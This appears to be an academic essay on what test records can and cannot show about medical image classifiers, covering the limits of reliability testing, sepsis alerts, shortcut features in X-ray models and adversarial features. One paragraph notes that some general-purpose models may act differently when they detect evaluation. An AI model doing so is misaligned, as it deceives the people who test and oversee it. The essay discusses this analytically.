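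Littlewood and Strigini also consider a program that has run for *t* hours without failing. For an observer who began with no opinion about its reliability, the probability that it will last another *s* hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*), so it has only an even chance of lasting another *t* hours. An observer who had good evidence beforehand can expect more. But after 1,000 hours of testing, she can give the program even odds of lasting a million hours only if she more or less believed that at the start.

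This helps the case for mechanistic understanding, because such a strong belief needs a basis that the tally can't supply. But Littlewood and Strigini also found limits in the other sources of confidence that engineers use. A mathematical proof, for example, is about a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. A developer's good reputation doesn't add much either. If ten earlier products all met their targets and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is 11/12. Durán's indicators of reliability include a technique's history of success, and a short history supports roughly this much confidence.

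Adding a second checker usually helps less than people expect. Butler and Finelli discuss three separately written programs that vote, each wrong once in a million times. If their mistakes were independent, two or more would be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. But some inputs may be hard for all three programs, and engineers could establish that joint failures are rare enough only by testing for them, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same standard. Similarly, if a hospital has a radiologist read every X-ray after the classifier, and each misses 5% of pneumonias, the hospital can't assume that together they miss only 0.25%, because both may miss the same faint shadow.

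Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate far longer tests. But they say that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the program that marks the answers is correct. For classifiers, marking the answers correctly is often the main obstacle. A computer can label 300,000 X-rays quickly, but somebody has to know which of those patients had pneumonia. If one in a hundred of the reference diagnoses is wrong, the test can't confirm an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

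These limits on testing do not mean that a hospital should demand aircraft standards. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could often reduce the risk because surgeons are known to make mistakes. With a few thousand well-chosen patients, a hospital can test whether a classifier misses fewer pneumonias than its radiologists do. The limits matter most for mistakes that are very rare and very harmful, such as the one about the child's collapsed lung in the example of Humphreys's worry.

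A track record may not fully carry over when developers change the classifier. Littlewood and Strigini point out that correcting one fault may introduce another, and that the only way to be confident it hasn't seems to be a long run without failures afterwards. Retraining a network can alter all its weights at once. The old version's 3,000 cases without a failure are some evidence about the new version, but nobody should simply add them to its total.

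### What a positive label is worth

Even a classifier with a low error rate can produce positive labels that are mostly wrong, as the earlier table of two hospitals showed for a classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, and half of 10,000 patients have pneumonia. The classifier finds 4,750 of the 5,000 cases and raises 250 false alarms, so 95% of its positive labels are right. If only 100 patients have pneumonia, it finds 95 of them but raises 495 false alarms among the other 9,900. Only 95 of its 590 positive labels, or about 16%, are then right.

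The reason is easier to see in terms of odds. A patient with pneumonia is 19 times as likely to get a positive label as a patient without it (95% versus 5%), so a positive label multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 19. Even odds become 19 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99.

For 95% of positive labels in the second group to be correct, a positive label would have to multiply the odds of disease by nearly 1,900. At the same sensitivity, the classifier could then raise a false alarm for only about one in 2,000 healthy patients. By the rule of three, the hospital would have to test almost 6,000 healthy patients without a false alarm to support a claim that the rate is that low. Screening for rare diseases is therefore difficult because it requires both a very low false alarm rate and a large test to show that the classifier achieves it.

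The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay at 95% when prevalence changes, but they may not. A hospital where pneumonia is common might see more advanced cases, which are easier to spot.

### Reliable over which cases?

Both calculations depend on future patients resembling those in the test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, state three conditions that together allow someone to infer a classifier's expected error from its test score. The test data must be independent of the classifier, sampled independently from one fixed distribution, and large enough. A bigger sample helps only with the last condition. Grote and colleagues add that using a classifier can change the distribution. If doctors treat flagged patients earlier, for instance, the classifier will receive fewer X-rays of advanced disease.

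No future patient resembles the test patients in every respect, so someone has to decide which resemblances matter. Reliabilists face much the same difficulty, called the generality problem. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman gave the best-known statement of it in 1998. The problem arises because the process behind any belief fits both broad and narrow descriptions. In an example from PhilPapers, an index of philosophical writing, a man believes he is looking at a computer. The process behind his belief is vision, but it is also vision in good conditions, and vision in good conditions at this exact time and place. The success rate differs depending on which description is used, so reliabilists need a principled reason for choosing one.

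Suppose the classifier labels an 80-year-old woman's X-ray, taken with a portable scanner, "pneumonia". Its positive labels might be right 90% of the time overall, 80% for images from portable scanners, and 60% for portable-scanner images of patients over 75. If the hospital narrows the description until it fits only this woman, the figure becomes either 100% or 0%. All these figures could be correct, and the track record doesn't determine which one the doctor should use.

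In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, Buijsman (2023) uses machine learning to argue that measuring reliability over all possible inputs asks too much. Many possible images are meaningless static, which almost any image classifier will get wrong. Good classifiers can also fail on realistic images. In one experiment he cites, a classifier recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97% of possible poses, and it labelled a motor scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute. If failures like these counted against every judgement, nobody could get a justified belief from a classifier, and Buijsman thinks people clearly can.

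He doesn't think reliabilists can solve this by describing the process more and more narrowly. Jack Lyons's example of somebody who multiplies by adding shows why. Adding gives the right answer for 2 × 2, so "adding when both numbers are 2" never fails, but nobody would call it a good way to multiply.

Buijsman instead keeps the description broad and restricts the cases used to measure reliability. If the classifier says "hammer", the relevant cases are those where it says "hammer" or should have. Of these, only inputs similar enough to the actual one count. As an example, he cites a similarity formula that adds up the differences between two inputs, after dividing each by how much that variable typically varies, so that a difference in income, say, doesn't swamp a difference in age. The range of similar inputs must be reasonably wide, and the classifier's success within it must not be an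 accident.

This view is attractive partly because it allows the same classifier to justify some beliefs and not others. Buijsman mentions software that classified people's gender from photographs with about 99% accuracy for white men but only 65% for the group on which it did worst. On his account, its label for a white man's face might justify a belief, while its label for a black woman's face would not.

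The obvious objection is that choosing a measure of similarity is as hard as choosing a description of the process. If a patient stands slightly further to the left, nearly every pixel of her X-ray changes, although a radiologist would see no important difference. Yet changing a single pixel can sometimes change a classifier's answer completely. A good measure would have to weight whatever affects the classifier's success, and we can't learn what that is from a tally alone. Buijsman could rightly reply that a rough measure is still enough to set aside static and overturned buses, but it doesn't help much with the 80-year-old woman, where we are unsure which of several plausible groups to use.

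He also leaves the account of accidental success for later work. David Henderson and Terence Horgan imagine Fortuna, who has seen only one barn, a yellow one, and now takes every yellow building for a barn. She is in a district full of fake barns, but every yellow building there happens to be a real barn. Her record there is perfect by pure luck. A classifier's record at one hospital could be lucky in the same way, and more tests at that hospital wouldn't reveal the luck.

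### Sepsis alerts in Michigan

One model used by hundreds of hospitals had a track record that didn't carry over. Epic, an American company that supplies hospitals with electronic records, built the model to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and reported areas under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83.

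In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The area under the curve was 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 stays in which the patient had sepsis. Only 12% of the alerts were correct. An alert multiplied the odds of sepsis by about 2, far less than the factor of 19 in the pneumonia example.

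Epic objected that the researchers hadn't tuned the model, as hospitals should before using it. Moving the threshold would have traded missed cases for false alarms, but it couldn't have improved the area under the curve, which covers every threshold. In 2022 Epic released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data first. Two years later, another Michigan team, led by Fahad Kamran, examined when the original model had produced its high scores. Its area under the curve was 0.87 when they counted scores from the whole stay, but 0.62 when they counted only those from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was close to chance when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Much of the model's apparent success seems to have come from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

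This case counts against relying on the developer's own figures. People sometimes also use it to argue against opaque AI, which it doesn't support very well. Epic didn't publish the model's details, but it was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and is far simpler than a neural network. Researchers also discovered the problem by counting cases in another hospital, which is what defenders of reliability evidence recommend.

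### Equal scores, different networks

A good test score doesn't show what a classifier has learned, which makes testing at another hospital more urgent. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 by training sets of networks in the same way on the same data, changing only the random numbers that training started from. The networks in each set were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but they differed considerably on stress tests, such as pixelated photographs or pictures of the retina from a type of camera that was missing from the training data.

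D'Amour and colleagues called this *underspecification*, because the data and the test score don't determine which of many equally high-scoring networks training will produce. A hospital that buys one of them has in effect picked it at random, and can't tell from the ordinary test score whether it got a good one.

Later work showed that ordinary scores are still useful. In 2021 John Miller and colleagues compared many image classifiers and found that those that scored higher on familiar data usually did better on unfamiliar data too. This is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' result, because Miller and colleagues compared classifiers of very different quality, while D'Amour and colleagues compared networks with nearly the same ordinary scores. A hospital can reasonably use ordinary scores to reject bad classifiers, but it needs stress tests to choose between good ones.

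### What a benchmark measures

Many published scores come from benchmarks, which are standard public tests for comparing systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a benchmark score at best measures performance on one dataset and one problem, and that any larger conclusion needs further assumptions. They borrow a procedure from psychological testing that makes these assumptions explicit. A hospital using it would first state its conclusion precisely, for example that the classifier will find pneumonia in its emergency patients. It would then list what has to be true for the score to support this, such as that the benchmark's labels match what the hospital's doctors mean by pneumonia. Finally, it would look for evidence for and against each assumption and narrow its conclusion to what the evidence supports.

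Test data must be independent of the model, which is increasingly hard to ensure for models trained on large parts of the web, where the test questions may also appear. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that even one copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate a model's score. They add that benchmarks stop being informative when leading models reach the top of the scale, often long before the models have the wider ability people care about.

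Barez and colleagues also warn that some models may behave differently when they detect signs that they are being evaluated. Testing such a model would itself make past cases differ from future ones in a relevant way, and 300,000 clean cases would show only how it behaves in tests. There is little reason to suspect this of a network that receives an X-ray and returns a number. It is a more serious possibility for general-purpose models that people also use to sort texts or patient records, and a longer test of the same kind would not rule it out.

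### Improving the record from outside

People can fix many of the other weaknesses without examining the classifier's internal workings. The most important step is external validation, which means testing it on data from a site that played no part in its development, as Wong and colleagues did. But when we predict how a classifier will do at a hospital that has never used it, each hospital already tested counts as one independent case, however many patients it has. A classifier that worked well at all of ten randomly chosen hospitals could still fail at up to 26% of hospitals, by the same 95% standard. Testing ten thousand more patients from those ten hospitals would hardly change this figure.

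Separate results for subgroups can expose failures that an average hides, such as those of the gender classifier, but each result then rests on fewer cases. If the classifier makes no errors on 3,000 patients, divided equally into ten groups, the results support only the claim that the error rate in each group is below 1 in 100. If the hospital checks twenty groups using a test with a 5% false alarm rate, it should expect one of them to look bad by chance. It would do better to choose in advance a few groups where it has some reason to expect trouble, such as patients with old scarring, and collect extra cases from them.

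Results from before deployment also go out of date. Buijsman gives the example of programs that predicted demand for products accurately until the COVID-19 pandemic, when people began buying far more face masks and hand gel. To notice such changes, a hospital could check a random sample of 100 labels each month. If the classifier is normally wrong 5% of the time, the sample would contain ten or more mistakes by chance in about one month in 35. If a new scanner doubled the error rate to 10%, this would happen in slightly over half of months, so the hospital would probably notice within two or three months. The same sample would be almost useless for detecting a rise in the error rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

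The sample must include negative labels. Hospitals tend to follow up patients whom the classifier flags and send the others home, so missed cases may never enter the record. Acting on a positive label can also hide whether it was right. Salako and Muhammad describe this problem in self-driving cars. If the safety system brakes and nothing happens, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to judge whether the braking was necessary. They also show that a failure log that doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use it cautiously.

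Monitoring is safer if a hospital extends the classifier's use gradually. At first, the classifier might decide only which X-rays a radiologist reads sooner, so that mistakes do less harm while the hospital gathers evidence. For failures too rare to measure before deployment, this may be the only way to gather evidence at an acceptable risk.

A classifier can also abstain, by passing a case to a person instead of labelling it. In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out when it should. If a referral is a fifth as bad as a mistake, for instance, the classifier should refer any case in which its best guess has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. Suppose it would make 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and 30 of them are among the 100 cases it is least sure about. Referring those 100 would reduce the error rate among the cases it labels from 5% to 2.2%.

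This works only if the classifier is less confident when it is wrong, and on unfamiliar inputs it often isn't. The vision system that called the scooter a parachute did so with high confidence. Buijsman notes that even classifiers with an "I don't know" category would probably let many nonsensical images through. Developers can add a separate check that compares each new X-ray with the training images and refers those that look too different to a radiologist, but choosing a measure of similarity is difficult. The check may also refer too many images. If it refers every portable-scanner image, the classifier's record on the remaining images may be excellent, but an emergency department that relies on portable scanners will get little use from the classifier.

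## Right answers that rest on the wrong features

A classifier can get familiar images right for a bad reason, and referring unfamiliar ones to a radiologist doesn't help with this. It may label an X-ray "pneumonia" because of a marker that a technician left in the corner, and the patient may really have pneumonia. The marker is a *shortcut*, a feature that correlates with the category in the available data but has no stable connection with it. In the track record, this success looks the same as one based on the patient's lungs.

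### How a shortcut earns a good score

Suppose a hospital's chest ward puts a metal marker in the corner of its X-rays and other departments don't. The hospital tests a classifier on 500 patients with pneumonia and 500 without. The marker appears on the X-rays of 475 patients with pneumonia and 25 without. A classifier that reads only the marker gets 950 of the 1,000 right, for an accuracy of 95%. At a second hospital, where half of all X-rays have the marker whether or not the patient is ill, the same classifier gets about half right, no better than chance. Testing another 100,000 patients at the first hospital would only make the 95% figure more precise.

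A classifier that has also learned something about lungs may do no better. Suppose haze appears in 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 20% of those without, and that haze and the marker are unrelated within each group. Haze then multiplies the odds of pneumonia by 4, while the marker multiplies them by 19 at the first hospital, so the classifier follows the marker whenever the two conflict.

| What the classifier uses | Accuracy at the first hospital | Accuracy at the second hospital |
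|---|---|---|
| Marker only | 95% | 50% |
| Haze only | 80% | 80% |
| Both, weighted by how well they predict at the first hospital | 95% | 50% |

Anyone who chose among these by their scores at the first hospital would reject the only useful one. Training has the same bias, because it adjusts the weights to lower the penalty on that hospital's images.

### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found something similar in real data. They rebuilt CheXNet and used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, Mount Sinai in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

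A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together had an area under the curve of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources. It scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from Indiana. The network could score higher on the mixture than on either part because the score depends only on ranking patients with pneumonia above those without. In the mixture, about nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and eight in ten of the others came from NIH. A network that can tell the hospitals apart can therefore rank most pairs correctly by placing Mount Sinai patients higher. Zech and colleagues confirmed this with a rule that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. It scored 0.861 without using the X-rays.

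Networks can tell the hospitals apart. One trained to identify which hospital an image came from made 14 mistakes on 30,450 test images from NIH and Mount Sinai. The researchers then tested whether a network would use this difference. They assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

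| Pneumonia rate in the training data (Mount Sinai / NIH) | Area under the curve, new images from both | Area under the curve, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from familiar sources, but it did no better on images from Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the right-hand column is too uncertain to establish how much worse the unbalanced networks became there, but the gap between the columns is much firmer evidence.

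External data exposed this fault, and an experiment on the training data explained it. Heatmaps also showed that the network that recognised NIH images responded strongly to the metal tokens technicians use to mark left and right. But when Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. So an engineer who blacked out the token and saw no change in the label could not conclude that the network had ignored the hospital.

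Using X-rays from only one hospital doesn't fully protect against this either. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

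Networks trained only on NIH data or only on Mount Sinai data did about as well on Indiana's data as on data from their own hospital, but each did worse on the other hospital's data.

### Covid and the letters in the corner

Early Covid classifiers were even more likely to learn shortcuts, because their developers often took the images of patients with and without Covid from different places. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this method in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020). Their positive images were 408 X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites, and their negative images came from the NIH collection. A classifier could therefore tell positive images from negative ones by any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering.

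The networks did very well on held-back images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia. Networks trained on the Valencian images instead failed on the first set in much the same way. Simpler networks had the same problem. So did networks tested only against cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of Covid, which makes it less likely that the drop came from the two data sets having different standards for a positive case.

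To find out what the networks were using, DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps of individual X-rays. These sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the diaphragm, the edges of the image or the letters marking left and right. They also trained other networks to redraw Covid-negative X-rays so that they looked positive, and vice versa. The redrawn images had denser or clearer lungs, as one would hope, but many had also gained or lost lettering.

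The researchers then swapped the lettering between a positive and a negative X-ray. This multiplied the network's odds of Covid by about a million for the negative image and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Hardly any of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The researchers' figures come from a single pair of images, and the changes might be smaller in other pairs, but the results leave little doubt that lettering could determine the network's classification.

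The study's most troubling finding is that networks could also identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as familiar ones. If either is correlated with Covid in both places, a classifier can use it to pass an external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that external tests aren't enough and that developers should have to use explanation methods before any clinical deployment. Their own results support a slightly different policy, requiring developers to alter suspect features and see whether the classifier's output changes. The heatmaps suggested what to alter, but swapping the lettering between images showed that the suggestion was right, and a sceptical radiologist might have thought of that swap without a heatmap.

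Researchers can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training a classifier on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks trained to detect particular shortcuts. In COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, these networks could separate patients with and without Covid by the sharpness and contrast of the images. They found no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals. This kind of check can find only the shortcuts that the networks were trained to detect.

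In a 2025 paper, *The Illusion of Readiness*, Yu Gu and colleagues at Microsoft Research took multiple-choice medical questions that normally come with an image, removed the images, and gave the questions to leading general-purpose models, including GPT-5. The models still answered many of them correctly. This isn't always a fault, because a patient's history can point to a diagnosis on its own. But a hospital that took the original scores as a measure of how well the models read medical images would have been partly wrong. Here too, the researchers exposed the problem by altering the inputs, without needing to know how the models worked.

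### A rule about asthma

In the 1990s, Rich Caruana and his colleagues worked on a project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. They encountered a fault that testing with altered letters or another hospital's data would not have been the obvious way to find. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, explains why the project decided against using its most accurate models, which were neural networks. On one data set, a neural network scored an area under the curve of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression.

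Another model in the project learned explicit rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract of a later talk, the doctors whom the researchers consulted thought this was probably a true pattern. Patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they survived more often than other patients. If a hospital had sent them home because of their low predicted risk, they would have missed the treatment that kept their risk low.

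The team never examined the neural network to see whether it had learned the same pattern. They inferred that it must have, because it had trained on the same data and was better at finding patterns. They could have retrained the network to correct how it handled asthma, but they worried about what else it might have learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially good care, and the network would then recommend sending them home too. They chose logistic regression instead, because anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

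Caruana and colleagues later applied a more flexible readable model to 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11% of whom had died. The model adds up a separate score for each of 46 features, such as age and heart rate, and for ten pairs of features. Because each score depends on only one or two features, a doctor can inspect its graph and redraw it if it makes no medical sense. The model had an area under the curve of 0.857, slightly above logistic regression at 0.843 and random forests, a less readable method, at 0.846. It learned the asthma pattern again, and it also scored chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk, possibly for the same reason.

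The team found this fault in a readable model, though none of them had thought to look for it. External testing might well have missed it, because the prediction would also hold at other hospitals if they too send patients with asthma to intensive care. An engineer could have found the pattern in the neural network by adding "asthma" to a few hundred patient records and watching the predicted risk fall, but she would have needed a reason to try it.

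None of these discoveries required mechanistic understanding of a neural network. Zech and colleagues used images from elsewhere and changed the training data, DeGrave and colleagues altered X-rays, and Caruana's team examined a different model. But an ordinary track record would not have been enough either, because in each case people had to learn which features mattered and know enough about hospitals to see what was wrong with them. A computer scientist who didn't know about intensive care might have accepted the asthma rule as an interesting discovery.

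### Vandenburgh's argument

Most of these classifiers did badly somewhere, so all this could be just a warning about accuracy. The philosopher Jonathan Vandenburgh (2023) goes further in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*. He argues that even a classifier that is reliable in practice may be unable to give its users knowledge if it relies on the wrong features, and that in that case they shouldn't trust it.

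He begins with a Gettier case, in which a justified belief is true only by luck. A woman glances at a clock that shows 8:14 and believes that it is 8:14. She is right, and she has no reason to doubt the clock, but it has stopped. Similarly, a Covid classifier might be highly accurate but rely partly on the space above the patient's shoulders. If it correctly labels a patient "Covid" because of how the patient stood, its user seems to be in a similar position to the woman.

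Vandenburgh acknowledges that the comparison is not exact. Reading clocks is generally a good way to tell the time, and the woman is unlucky to have found a broken one, whereas the classifier relies on posture in its normal operation. He therefore offers a second comparison, with the Blue Bus case from legal philosophy. A bus has caused a crash, nobody knows whose it was, and the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. Blaming Blue Bus for every such crash would be right about 80% of the time. Yet most people think that a court can't determine who caused this crash from that figure alone, and that it would be wrong to punish the company on that basis.

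The program that prints "no pneumonia" for everybody comes close to judging patients by the group they belong to. The rule that ranked patients by hospital is a clearer example, since it gave every Mount Sinai patient the same score. A network that examines each X-ray seems to do more, but if it is responding to the hospital's marker, it is still judging the patient by her group.

Vandenburgh thinks the *safety condition* from the theory of knowledge explains what goes wrong in these cases. It says that a person knows something only if her belief could not easily have been false. Philosophers usually state it in terms of possible worlds, which are ways things might have been. A belief is safe if it is true in all the nearby possible worlds in which she holds it. The belief about the clock fails because she might easily have looked a minute later and still believed that it was 8:14. The belief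 about the bus also fails, because another company's bus might easily have caused the crash and the 80% figure would have been the same.

Applied to classifiers, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. To trust a classifier is to accept its labels as true without looking any further.
2. People should accept something in this way only if they are in a position to know it.
3. Nobody knows something that she could easily have believed falsely.
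4. When a label depends on a wrong feature, the classifier could easily have given the same label falsely.
5. So people shouldn't trust a classifier whose labels depend on wrong features, even if most of them are true.

Changing the target while keeping everything else the same tests the fourth premise in a particular case. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a gull on water. If someone replaces the gull with a warbler and the label is still "gull", the original label was unsafe. DeGrave and colleagues ran a similar test by combining healthy lungs with the background features of Covid patients' X-rays, and the networks did worse on those images.

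The condition can hold even when an irrelevant feature affects the calculation. Vandenburgh imagines a program that determines whether *x* is 0 or 1. It is also given an irrelevant number *y*, either 0 or 1, and it calculates *z* = *x* + 0.3*xy* and outputs "1" if *z* is more than 0.5. When *x* is 0, *z* is 0. When *x* is 1, *z* is 1 or 1.3, depending on *y*. An explanation method could correctly show that *y* affected the calculation, but the answer is always correct, so it is safe. A dubious feature in a heatmap is therefore a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove that the label is unsafe.

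Whether a classifier is safe depends on how likely deception is where it is used, not on whether it can withstand every possible attack. People can be fooled by mules disguised as zebras, but they still know a zebra when they see one if no one is playing tricks on them. Vandenburgh applies the same reasoning to changes in the mix of patients. A Covid classifier that mistakes SARS for Covid may give knowledge where SARS is very rare, but not in a hospital with many SARS patients, where it is in the same position as Henry among the barn facades.

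### If the wrong feature causes no errors

Reliabilists reply that a wrong feature matters only if it leads to wrong labels, a point for which Vandenburgh cites Abhishek Mishra. If the classifier relies on the marker and the marker stops correlating with pneumonia, the classifier's accuracy will fall, and reliabilists object to that loss of accuracy. If its accuracy never falls, it is hard to say what harm relying on the marker has done.

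This reply is stronger than it first appears, because a reliabilist can consider more than past mistakes. The marker classifier was right 95% of the time at the first hospital, but it has no propensity, in Durán's sense, to be right at hospitals in general. A reliabilist can therefore criticise it before it makes any mistakes at the second hospital.

Vandenburgh's account of nearby worlds also brings him closer to the reliabilist than he seems to intend. He says a classifier that uses water to identify gulls might be very reliable in the real world and still be unsafe. But when he discusses SARS, he suggests that a possibility is nearby if it is probable enough in the circumstances. If warblers almost never appear on water, then by this standard a warbler on water is not a nearby possibility, and the label "gull" is safe. Safety would then mean little more than a low risk of error where the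 classifier is used, which is what the reliabilist wanted.

Vandenburgh could instead say that the warbler is a nearby possibility because swapping the birds would be a small change, however rarely it happens. Lotteries give this some support. Someone who holds one of a million tickets has overwhelming evidence that it will lose, but many people deny that she *knows* this before the draw, because a small change would be enough to make it win. On this reading, safety requires more than reliability, but it's less obvious that a hospital should care about safety in this sense. Vandenburgh's second premise is plausible for accepting a label without further question, but much less so for starting antibiotics when pneumonia is only likely.

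The reliabilist's reply also overlooks that doctors combine a label with what they already know about the patient. In a 2021 report from the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave gives the example of a system that judges from an X-ray that a patient is elderly and infers that she is more likely to have Covid. He says the shortcut is "not wrong per se", but that a doctor would expect the finding to come from signs of disease in the image. Suppose the doctor has already taken the patient's age into account and thinks there is a 50% chance that she is ill. If a positive label normally multiplies the odds by 19, the doctor will now be 95% confident. But if the label reflects only the patient's age, it adds no information, and the doctor should still put the chance at 50%.

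Even if the classifier were as accurate as its makers claim, the doctor's confidence would still be badly mistaken. A reliabilist can count these mistakes by assessing the doctor and the classifier together. This preserves the principle that wrong features matter because of the errors they cause, but it also means that a hospital can't find all of those errors by checking the labels alone. Before the errors happen, knowing which feature the classifier uses may be the only warning.

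### What makes a feature wrong?

So far, "wrong feature" has covered metal markers, water, age and asthma, which have little in common. Vandenburgh describes shortcuts as features that are correlated with the target but causally disconnected from it. This description fits the marker, which neither causes pneumonia nor results from it, but not asthma, which affects a pneumonia patient's outcome.

Zech and colleagues discuss another example that is even harder to catch with external tests. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so X-rays of patients with collapsed lungs often show a tube. A classifier could learn to look for the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Because hospitals everywhere use this treatment, the classifier might pass one external test after another. But it would be useless in an emergency department, where patients with collapsed lungs haven't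 yet been diagnosed or had tubes inserted.

Whether a feature is good enough depends on whether its connection to the category will hold in the cases where people want to use the label. The tube is a good feature for counting last year's collapsed lungs from stored X-rays but a bad one for diagnosing a new patient. In a set of slides, Caruana (2022) calls the pneumonia model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients with asthma given the care they usually get, and the model predicts that correctly. A doctor deciding whether to send one of them home needs to know what would happen without that care.

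On this view, whether a feature is wrong depends on how the classifier is used, so nobody can tell by examining the classifier alone. This partly supports the reliabilist, because it defines wrong features by where they would mislead people. But it also makes a score less useful on its own, because a hospital has to know which features the classifier responds to before it can judge whether they would still indicate the right category in its own use.

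Whether people would use a feature themselves is a poor test of whether it is the wrong one for a classifier to use. Birdwatchers use habitat to identify birds, such as water for gulls, although the habitat is not part of the bird. Some features that no person uses, or could use, also turn out to be informative.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Researchers have long known that altering an image too slightly for people to notice can change a network's answer, for example from "dog" to "cat". Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the network is often responding to a real pattern in the data that people can't see, though many had taken the changed answers to be a malfunction.

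"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function *f* that assigns a number to an image *x*. In a task with two categories, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is *useful* if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero, meaning that it tends to point to the correct label. It is *robustly* useful if the average stays above zero after an opponent makes the most damaging small change allowed to each image. A feature that is useful but not robust helps with ordinary images, but an opponent can use it to mislead the classifier. Ordinary training rewards useful features whether or not they are robust.

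Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on images that, to a person, appeared to have the wrong labels. They took a photograph of, say, a dog, picked another category such as "cat", and altered the photograph imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat". After doing this for thousands of photographs, they trained a new network on the altered images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones.

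The new network classified about 63% of the normal photographs correctly, where guessing among the ten categories would get 10%, so the tiny alterations must have contained useful information. In a second version, all the photographs within each category received the same wrong label. A network that learned from what people can see would then have been wrong on every normal photograph, but this one was right about 44% of the time. The invisible patterns it learned to associate with "cat" must therefore also be present in photographs of real cats.

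Later work complicates this account. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile features tied to visible ones, such as small patterns that accompany a recognisable shape, from those that are only artefacts of a data set. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that the fragile features are much less useful to networks trained in other ways, for example by filling in missing parts of images, and compares them to shortcuts. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates alterations that exploit such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a flaw in one particular network's weights, a possibility Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for. So an invisible pattern may be a real mark of the category, a peculiarity of the photographs, or a defect of the network, and the original experiment doesn't show how often it is each of these.

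The philosopher Cameron Buckner takes up this question in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), asking whether we would use these features in our own categorisations if we could recognise them. His title refers to a puzzle of Nelson Goodman's. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone first examines it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two claims imply different colours for emeralds first examined from 2100 on. A hospital faces a more ordinary version of this problem with the marker and the haze.

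Goodman answered that people should rely on terms like "green" that have a history of successful predictions. This rules out "grue", but it would also rule out any pattern that only networks can find, because people have never had a word for it. Buckner thinks that would be too hasty. Some of these patterns may be real properties that only a non-human kind of perception can detect, while others may be artefacts of how networks process images, like the flare a camera lens adds to a photograph. Even an artefact can be informative to someone who knows its source; lens flare, for example, shows where the sun was. Buckner concludes that researchers need a theory for telling the two apart.

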